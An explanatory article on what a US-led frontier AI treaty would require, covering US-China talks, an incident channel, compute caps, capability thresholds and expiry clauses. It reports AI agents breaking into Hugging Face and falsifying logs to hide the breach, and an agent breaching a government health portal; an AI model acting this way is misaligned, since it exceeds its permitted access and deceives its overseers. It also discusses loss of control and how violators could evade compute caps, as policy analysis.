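# What a US-led treaty on frontier AI would need from the major AI countries

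## The proposed bargain and the state of the talks

A treaty on frontier AI would be an agreement among governments to limit the most capable general-purpose AI systems and work on their successors. Under a US-led treaty, the United States would restrain its own laboratories, which include most of the world's leading ones, if other countries restrained theirs to a comparable degree and no foreign rival could take the lead in the meantime. As of December 2026, no such treaty exists. The United States and China, the two countries whose consent matters most, have a dialogue, an agreement to set up a channel for reporting incidents, and a spoken understanding about military decisions, none of which limits what laboratories can build.

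### What each side would give and get

Laboratories create frontier models in training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips in a data centre work for weeks or months, adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the model does well at its task. Researchers call this computing work compute and measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The size of a run is the number of chips multiplied by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for a hundred days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures. Many treaty proposals set their limits in FLOP because inspectors can count chips and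 data centres but not ideas.

Under the bargain, the United States would forbid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other American developers to go past a set limit, and would have to let outsiders check that they had stopped. In return, foreign developers would stop at a comparable limit, which the United States cannot achieve through restraint at home. China would give up, or at least postpone, its attempt to overtake the United States, and would open its own data centres to checks. In return, its American competitors would stop extending their lead, and its networks would be less likely to be hit by someone else's accident. China would probably want more than that, and US export controls, which are national rules restricting the sale of chips, chipmaking machines or models to other countries, are an obvious thing to bargain over.

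Other governments matter to the deal because a laboratory that cannot train a model at home might train it abroad, and because the supply of advanced chips depends on a handful of countries. One is the Netherlands, home of ASML, whose machines the most advanced chip factories need. These governments would agree not to supply or host anyone who stayed outside the deal, and in exchange they could ask for access to the technology or a say in the rules.

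The treaty's effect on the American lead depends on what "comparable" means. If every country accepts the same ceiling, those behind can catch up and the American lead may disappear, though the United States cannot fall behind as long as everyone complies. If each country instead freezes at its current level, the United States keeps its lead and China has to agree to stay second. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the United States has an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. If he is right, both countries have a reason to keep racing.

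Open-weight models make limits harder to enforce. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the models. Governments cannot recall the files once people have downloaded them, so any limit has to take effect before publication. This issue is especially relevant to China. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

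### Why some people want limits

The worries fall roughly into misuse and loss of control. Misuse means using a capable model to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that the system acts in ways its developers did not intend and cannot stop. That worry grows with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. (President Donald Trump and his officials use "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, so an American document that uses the phrase may be about ordinary systems.) According to VOA, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control alongside a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field.

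Loss of control became a more concrete concern in July 2026. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide the breach. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA described both cases as examples of what an American-Chinese warning system might have to handle. The cases are good evidence that agents already cross boundaries their developers meant to hold, and that the damage can occur in another country. They provide less support for limiting training, because a cap on future training runs would not affect models that already exist.

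The argument for slowing development itself rests more on where AI is heading. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. It believes this has brought the prospect of systems that improve themselves without human involvement much closer. The institute warned that AI could outgrow people's means of supervising and controlling it if development continues as it is now, though it called itself highly uncertain. HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026) reports the letter's conclusion and a blunter one, that no reliable evidence shows today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. This is specialists' judgement about a trend, and someone who expects the trend to flatten will see less need for a treaty.

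Proposals for international oversight of AI predate these events. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that superintelligence would probably need a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the next month that he was favourable to the idea. Proposals in 2024 outlined what states might offer one another. In *Chips for Peace*, for example, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies share the benefits of AI with states that accept safety rules. By 2025 there was draft treaty language, including a full agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that frontier development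 should slow down, and the largest developers have continued to ask for more oversight, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The companies that a treaty would bind are therefore partly on record in favour of something like it, but their governments have moved much less.

### The record between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting dedicated to AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. They exchanged views but issued no joint statement. Six months later, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement about one use of AI. It did not provide for inspections or limit what AI systems either country could train.

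AI governance came up again at the Beijing summit of May 2026, during the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) records an agreement to build a relationship of "strategic stability". South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that the Chinese government then confirmed the two countries would hold a formal dialogue, with misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs as a shared concern. In DigiChina's forum of specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

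Planning continued over the summer. According to Asia Times (2026), frontier model risks and intellectual property protection were to lead the agenda for Xi's return visit to Washington, while Chinese commentators suspected that the Americans wanted talks because they feared losing the race. By 24 September the two governments had held what Roytburg called their first AI dialogue, evidently not counting the Geneva meeting under Biden.

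The Washington summit that week produced the most formal results so far. Each government published its own text, and the two nearly match. The American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The text from China's State Council, as given in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which the Chinese text doesn't use. This difference is harmless in an announcement but would matter in a treaty, where a definition decides which systems the rules cover.

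### The incident channel

People have compared the channel to the nuclear hotline, and the purpose is similar, since each side wants to be able to tell the other quickly that something has gone wrong and that it was not an attack. The White House gave no starting date, and it is still unclear which incidents would justify a call or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

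Several specialists have told VOA how the gaps might be filled. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents to it, so that it knows about the incidents it is meant to share. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign the task to technical staff, perhaps in their existing AI safety institutions. Triolo's likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which is close to what happened at Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would reserve the channel for events that do grave physical or economic damage, for example if an AI system accidentally launched a cyberattack that forced a hospital to close, so the Hugging Face break-in might not meet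 his threshold.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction matters for a hotline because a government that receives a warning must decide whether to believe the event was an accident. She said both leaders should be told quickly if an incident involved nuclear command-and-control systems. Triolo added that the channel could stay useful when relations worsen, but that how long it lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful report on a rogue agent reveals something about what the agent can do, which is information a rival would want.

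Even a channel that worked perfectly would not change the pace of development, but it would matter to a treaty indirectly. A government that can't collect incident reports from its own companies can't certify that they are keeping to a limit, so the domestic half of Triolo's list is groundwork for both the channel and a treaty. McGuire thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allows, though he saw value in dialogue as a way to build confidence.

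### Shenzhen

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, set out the American aims on 10 November, a week before the third Trump-Xi meeting of the year. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He also expected the sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. Bessent did not propose a limit on models, but shared testing methods could one day help two countries decide whether a model has exceeded an agreed one.

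Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On its face, this agreement goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

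Nobody outside the talks can tell how firm the understanding is. VOA reported that it appears in no written statement from the talks. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), and the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points to the question any drafter would have to settle, which is whether a commander satisfies the rule by approving a whole operation or a person must confirm each strike. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work in practice. For now the understanding is one side's oral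 account of a principle for the use of AI in war, and it would not stop civilian laboratories from training larger models.

In the same week as the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Bessent saw no conflict between the talks and the restrictions. He said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That position is coherent, but it falls short of supporting a bargain in which those laboratories slow down.

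### What Trump has said

Negotiators have to account for Trump's mixed statements on AI. Before the September summit, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same. At APEC on 19 November he was harsher about international rules, saying "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". In the same speech, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), he called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

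A day later, back at the White House, Trump said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", and announced that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) treats this as a real change for a president who had insisted that regulation would hold America back and help China. He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when they would be negotiated. In the same briefing he pressed for more data centres in the United States and announced penalties for companies that try to build them abroad, so there is little basis for reading a limit on compute into his remarks.

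The two November statements are compatible if Trump rejects the international body but will consider a deal between two leaders. His officials' conduct in the G20, the group of major economies that the United States chairs in 2026, fits that reading. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported in September that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. But "anything to control" is broad, and he may have been improvising on the 20th, when his cyber director had just lost the job over technology outages at home. It is safer to infer only that a two-country text has a better chance with this president than a new agency does. At home he has preferred voluntary promises, such as the White House Accord with six American technology companies, which binds no foreign developer.

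### The Miami summit

The next opportunity for talks is the G20 leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has told Fox News that Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of 2026. AsiaOne expected that meeting to address the unfinished import-duty cuts and the future of the tariff truce.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in Miami, and Burnham wants to use it to secure what he calls a compact on AI at the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. The compact would be built on human control, transparency, independent verification of development and wider benefits. Few people know what form it would take, and it would need the approval of both Washington and Beijing. Burnham has said he will outline his ideas in Florida, but enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying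 reporting by Politico, suggests that he will probably avoid any substantial move there and open private conversations instead. He has conceded that the world cannot wait until November 2027 to act.

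## Choosing what to limit and when the limits end

Neither Trump nor Xi has said what their joint guardrails would restrict. A treaty could limit the compute used to train a model, the research that improves models, the capabilities a finished model shows in tests, or the pace at which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Each limit needs a unit of measurement and someone both governments trust to do the measuring. All of them also go out of date, some much faster than others.

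### A cap on training compute

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI put a compute cap into treaty language in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition of signatories, and each could veto its decisions.

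Developers could train models freely below 10²² FLOP and would need permission between 10²² and 10²⁴. The parties would ban training above 10²⁴. For post-training, the ban would start at 10²³. Post-training normally means further training of a finished base model, but the draft also uses the term for any training of a model that predates the agreement. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. The lower threshold is meant to stop anyone from heavily modifying these models.

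Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much compute as the ceiling allows, and training DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, took three times as much as the ceiling allows. Scher and colleagues chose the figure because they don't expect models of that size to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms and wanted to leave room for better ones. Arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. START, the 1991 US-Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, required each side to phase out more than 4,000 warheads.

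Before a run that needs permission, the developer would estimate the total FLOP, and its government would send that estimate, the training code and the data to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical agency. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and either side could refuse. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, so a developer might argue that each of those operations should count for less. The draft closes this loophole by setting the count at either the raw number of operations or the equivalent at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher.

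A developer could still train on chips that nobody knows about, so each country would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them into declared facilities. After that, they would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

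An unregistered group with 16 chips, the cluster limit, could pass the permission threshold of 10²² FLOP within weeks but would need years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins. If each chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed, the 16 together perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50 per cent use and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed. A capable violator would probably come closer to their figures.

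The margin is smaller for post-training. The same 16 chips reach 10²³ FLOP in about six months at the slower rate and in about ten weeks at the faster one. A group with a cluster just small enough to escape registration could therefore take a published model and post-train it beyond the legal limit within a year. The technical body could lower the cluster limit, and Scher and colleagues mention eight chips as a possibility, but they already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

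A training cap also leaves people free to run existing models. This seemed reasonable in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that those models weren't obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence research much. They warned that once such models existed, a treaty would have to control their use too, with more invasive checks. Their judgement now looks dated. A year later, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reported that Anthropic's models significantly outperform people given the same time on an AI research task that involves speeding up the training of a model. This is one company's result on one kind of task, but the draft assumed people would still be doing that kind of work.

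### Why a fixed cap erodes

A cap limits the number of operations used in training, but the danger comes from the capabilities of the resulting model. Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years after signing would achieve as much as a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the day of signing, which is more compute than GPT-4 took. After a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, small enough to need no permission, would match one that the treaty had originally banned.

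The cluster limit would have to shrink at the same rate to keep catching the same capabilities, from 16 chips to about five after one year and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues extend this reasoning to consumer computers, which would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and don't think it would be right to try.

The threefold rate may be an underestimate. IFP suggests that efficiency could be improving at least tenfold a year, on a broader measure that includes gains from data, post-training and the software built around a model. At that rate, it would take only two years for a run that needs no permission to match one that was originally banned. Over five years the two rates compound to roughly 240-fold and 100,000-fold, so nobody signing a five-year cap today could say what level of capability it would permit in its final year.

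Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. A jump like this could make the cap less effective without the warning that a gradual decline would give inspectors.

Repeatedly lowering the cap could offset its erosion. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. A cap of this kind will tend to loosen, because it erodes without anyone's consent and any lasting correction needs the approval of two rivals.

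### A ban on dangerous research

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well. The restrictions would cover training methods that make general-purpose systems significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also cover work that helps a violator hide, such as ways of training across scattered small clusters, better AI chip manufacturing, and more efficient chip designs. A division of the technical body would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish.

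Under the draft, research on particular applications would stay legal, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The technical body could also exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology from the training limits, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, if neither the United States nor China objected.

This limit requires counting people and projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier work. A broader count would include about 70,000 people who attend the top conferences and around a million employees of the main hardware companies. Each country would set up or empower an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations.

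The boundary between restricted and permitted research is harder to police than the number of researchers. A technique that helps a drug-discovery model learn from less data may help a general-purpose model just as much. The categories would also need constant revision as the field changes. A handful of people working on an unfamiliar approach to AI might need only ordinary computers, and the draft relies on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to notice them. The method also assumes that people do the research, so that inspectors can track their jobs and interview them. As AI systems do more of the research, inspectors will learn less from those interviews.

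The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 provides some American precedent. It made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen produced it. Whether that is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the whole package would forgo useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. It would also give up the American lead, because OpenAI and DeepSeek would train under the same limit, which makes the draft an awkward fit for a US-led treaty. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction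 justifies them. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent could accept every technical step in the draft and still reject it.

### Limits on what models can do

Compute and research are proxies for the model abilities that people fear. An agreement could instead name the dangerous abilities directly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives the examples of a system that can copy itself without help, carry out cyberattacks at a certain level, or do a large share of today's intellectual work. Several AI companies already base their safety policies on thresholds like these.

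A limit on capabilities wouldn't weaken as algorithms improve, because it would cover a dangerous model however little compute was used to train it. It wouldn't need an expiry date if its definition of the danger were accurate. Testing would fall to outside evaluators or government bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates frontier models.

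Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities, but the main problem is that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. By the time a test reveals a forbidden ability, the model exists and someone could steal or publish it. Tests can also miss abilities, and a new way of prompting an old model may greatly improve its performance, so an earlier pass may no longer hold. Finke adds that nobody has yet defined capability levels in a way that would withstand determined attempts to game them, and that governments may disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict.

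These weaknesses suggest using capability tests to adjust a compute cap, which can limit training before there is a model to test. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could test models trained within the limits and use the results to propose new thresholds. If a model trained with 10²³ FLOP proved unexpectedly capable, that would be a reason to lower the cap, though both lead governments would still have to agree.

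### Thresholds for automated AI research

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were concerned that AI systems would soon do all the work of building better AI. In response, IFP tried in its August plan to turn "pacing" into something a government could carry out.

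Under the plan, the government would first identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. No research would be slowed until a company crossed a threshold. The government would then encourage companies to move chips and staff out of that research and into selling and applying existing models, making models safer, or strengthening society's defences. IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines in advance, including how much human oversight automated research requires and how companies could shift resources without going out of business. IFP does not argue that automation has yet gone far enough to justify using the guidelines.

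IFP illustrates what the thresholds could look like but does not propose any of them. One could measure the speed of progress directly, as the improvement from one model to the next on tests that the models haven't yet mastered. Others would depend on particular dangers, such as an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption method, or helping to make an effective biological weapon with cheap, commercially available equipment. A threshold for loss of control might be a set amount of harm from incidents over a given period.

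Companies hold most of the information needed to measure the pace, such as how often people review an AI system's research, how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI systems, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. IFP asks companies to publish such data voluntarily and would reserve legal mandates for matters such as risk management and incident reports. It would also raise CAISI's budget to at least $84 million a year. These measures might give Washington a fair picture of American laboratories, but neither Washington nor Beijing would have reason to trust figures that the other country's companies chose to release.

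Even the companies' own evidence is hard to interpret. Anthropic's tests suggest that capabilities began growing faster with its recent Mythos models, but independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. IFP acknowledges that full automation might only sustain the present rate of progress. In that case, capabilities could climb steadily to a dangerous level without ever triggering a threshold based on speed. The tests also need regular replacement, because they stop registering improvement once models approach a perfect score.

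The plan's advantage is that people with different forecasts can accept it. It would slow an explosion in capabilities, and people who don't expect one can assume the limits will never affect them. IFP also fears that without a prepared response, a frightened public would demand something much cruder, such as a ban on new data centres. Scher and colleagues reject waiting on principle, arguing that researchers can't tell when a model will become dangerous, so limits have to take effect before anyone trains it.

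Under the plan, a company's breach of a threshold "would trigger consideration of efforts" to move resources. Yet IFP worries most about a scenario in which large jumps in capability arrive every week or even every day, leaving officials little time to consider anything. That vagueness is workable in a domestic policy, but two rival governments would need to write down beforehand what each must do, and by when. Otherwise, each would suspect the other of letting its laboratories carry on while it was still deciding how to respond.

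### How earlier treaties ended

Any of these limits needs a way to rise or lapse. Finke considers a compute cap like MIRI's, signed by NATO's members and China but not by some states with weaker but real AI capabilities. He assumes that no country can switch off another's chips, so a great power would comply mainly to avoid damaging its reputation. He expects a series of gradual increases in the cap, and he calls an event that allows an increase a "relaxation condition."

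Finke surveyed earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them defines when the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. Their clauses on ending mostly cover a country that wants to leave before then. Arms control treaties usually let a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

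Countries have used these exits in ways that others resented. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying it hindered defence against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise the withdrawal. Treaties with fixed terms haven't always ended calmly either. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, had a minimum term of about 14 years, and Japan gave notice early enough to end it as soon as that term was up. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a successor to the 1991 treaty, before the agreement's extension ran out.

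The ozone agreements have the best record, since no country has left them. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members mainly to research, because they weren't yet sure what to restrict. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke keeps the two steps but reverses their order, because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned. The restrictions would start at once, and the parties would work out afterwards when to lift them.

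### Conditions for raising the cap

Finke judges each possible condition by four criteria, which he ranks in the order accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. A condition is accurate if meeting it would show that the risks are really under control, even when companies have a financial stake in the result. Sovereignty is how much freedom a state keeps to change its mind. A condition is verifiable if all parties could tell that someone had met it, and it has precedent if similar clauses have worked before. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Trump's description of AI as "almost completely good" suggests much less fear than that. A government that feared AI less would give more weight to sovereignty and precedent.

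| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One shared international project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
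| Progress in preparedness, such as expert consensus | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body writes later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are Finke's own qualitative judgements, and some look generous. He gives the absence of incidents a high mark for verifiability, although he notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also stage an incident. More fundamentally, a period without incidents under a cap is weak evidence about the more powerful models that would follow.

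Progress in preparedness is the only condition that scores high on accuracy. Preparedness here means both safety research and society's ability to absorb shocks such as job losses or more capable cyberattacks. The signatories might appoint a council of experts and raise the cap when the council approves, but they would first have to decide what to ask it. If they ask how likely a catastrophe would be without the limits, members must weigh very different dangers against each other, and a government may be more or less cautious than its experts.

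A narrower technical question is easier to answer, but the answer can be falsely reassuring. Finke describes a system that its developers had hardened against misuse. Testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking it, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people got all ten within five days, so a council that had certified the system after the first round would have been wrong.

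Scher and colleagues set stricter conditions for lifting their limits. Possible conditions include a safety field with years of demonstrated success, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. It's hard to see how researchers could build that record while the cap keeps them from training the systems the methods would have to work on. Success with smaller models would be encouraging, but the parties would still have to decide how far to trust the methods on larger ones.

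Finke recommends the last row of the table. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it that address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The parties would then accept the conditions, extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. He thinks experts' beliefs will converge as the risks become more apparent, though he admits that a survey of American and Chinese specialists today would produce many contradictory answers. He can't grade the option on accuracy, his most important criterion, because the conditions don't exist yet. The recommendation is sensible if five years is enough to reach agreement, but otherwise it mostly postpones the argument.

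### Waiting for the limits to expire

Finke warns that if developers are confident governments won't renew the agreement, they can use its final period to prepare for its end. A cap on the size of a training run doesn't stop a company from buying chips, collecting data or saving up ideas. Suppose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP holds for five years while algorithms improve threefold a year. The first run after the cap expires would combine algorithms about 240 times more efficient with every chip the company had accumulated. The world could then get several years of progress in a few months, which is roughly what the treaty was meant to prevent.

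Finke suggests that the limits might have to cover such preparations, which would make them harder to enforce. The MIRI draft's research ban would help by slowing the growth in efficiency, as would its provision that the United States and China could together limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Raising the cap in small steps would also leave less to gain from hoarding. Tripling the cap would still be worth preparing for, but it wouldn't release five years of stored-up progress at once.

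The expiry date also gives lobbyists a target and gives power to whichever side prefers what happens if talks fail. Under Finke's plan, an extension needs agreement, so a government that wants the limits gone can refuse and wait. The MIRI draft has unlimited duration and changing it requires both lead governments to agree, so whichever of them wants to keep the limits can block a change. A country that expects to be ahead in five years will prefer Finke's rule. Drafters could reduce the problem by having the cap rise automatically, once and by a modest amount, if talks deadlock, which would give neither side everything it wanted.

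Letting the parties vote on the new organisation's conditions protects their sovereignty, but it also allows any of them to block a finding it dislikes. If the organisation reports that training is safe to resume, a government that has fallen behind may raise new doubts. If it reports the opposite, a government under pressure from its own companies may call the experts too cautious. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen group of signatories could be enough. For a US-led treaty, that group would have to include both Washington and Beijing, so the most likely dispute, between those two, would remain.

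### Leaving early

Finke would let a country withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. The number comes from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, but the quickest expansion of a frontier data centre so far took about four. A signatory that gave notice when construction began would be free to act by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010.

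The four-month notice period depends on where the cap is set. Finke assumes a limit close to what one large American data centre contributes to a current frontier run, so an outsider would have to build a data centre on that scale. A run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is far smaller. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s could finish it in 12 days, and 10,000 in little more than a day. An outsider that already had a modest data centre could therefore pass the limit long before a signatory's four months were over. Combining the two proposals would require recalculating the notice period.

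A short notice period also helps a signatory that wants to break out. It already has data centres, so it could prepare quietly, announce its withdrawal and start a large training run four months later. Scher and colleagues would instead require 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to hand over or disable its registered clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. This would protect the other signatories much better, but few governments would comply once they had decided that their supreme interests were at stake, and the requirement might deter governments from signing.

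If no capable country stayed outside the agreement, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Even without the clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes allows a party to withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the signatories would probably qualify. But the rule covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who had spent months discussing that possibility would struggle to argue that it was unforeseen.

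## Testing whether each country gains by signing

A country that can withdraw from a treaty at four months' notice will sign and stay only if membership is worth more to it than being outside. Following the rules must also be worth more to it than signing and then cheating. Researchers compare these options using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models of AI races give conflicting results, mostly because they are built on different assumptions about how dangerous a race would be and what each country would have after a joint halt.

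### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by building, whether or not the other builds, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. A promise to stop is therefore unreliable unless breaking it brings a penalty. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each country prefers restraint if it is sure of the other's, and builds only because it fears the other will. Countries in this position need reassurance about each other's restraint more than they need the threat of punishment.

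An example with invented numbers shows how close the two games are. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 30 to each country, winning the race 100, trailing −50, and a catastrophe −500 to both. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, so racing is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50) − 0.1 × 500 = −27.5 to each. A country that builds alone can take more care, so suppose the risk falls to 5 per cent. Building alone is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 500 = 70, and the country that held back gets 0.95 × (−50) − 0.05 × 500 = −72.5.

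| Illustrative payoffs | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 30 each | US −72.5, China 70 |
| **United States builds** | US 70, China −72.5 | −27.5 each |

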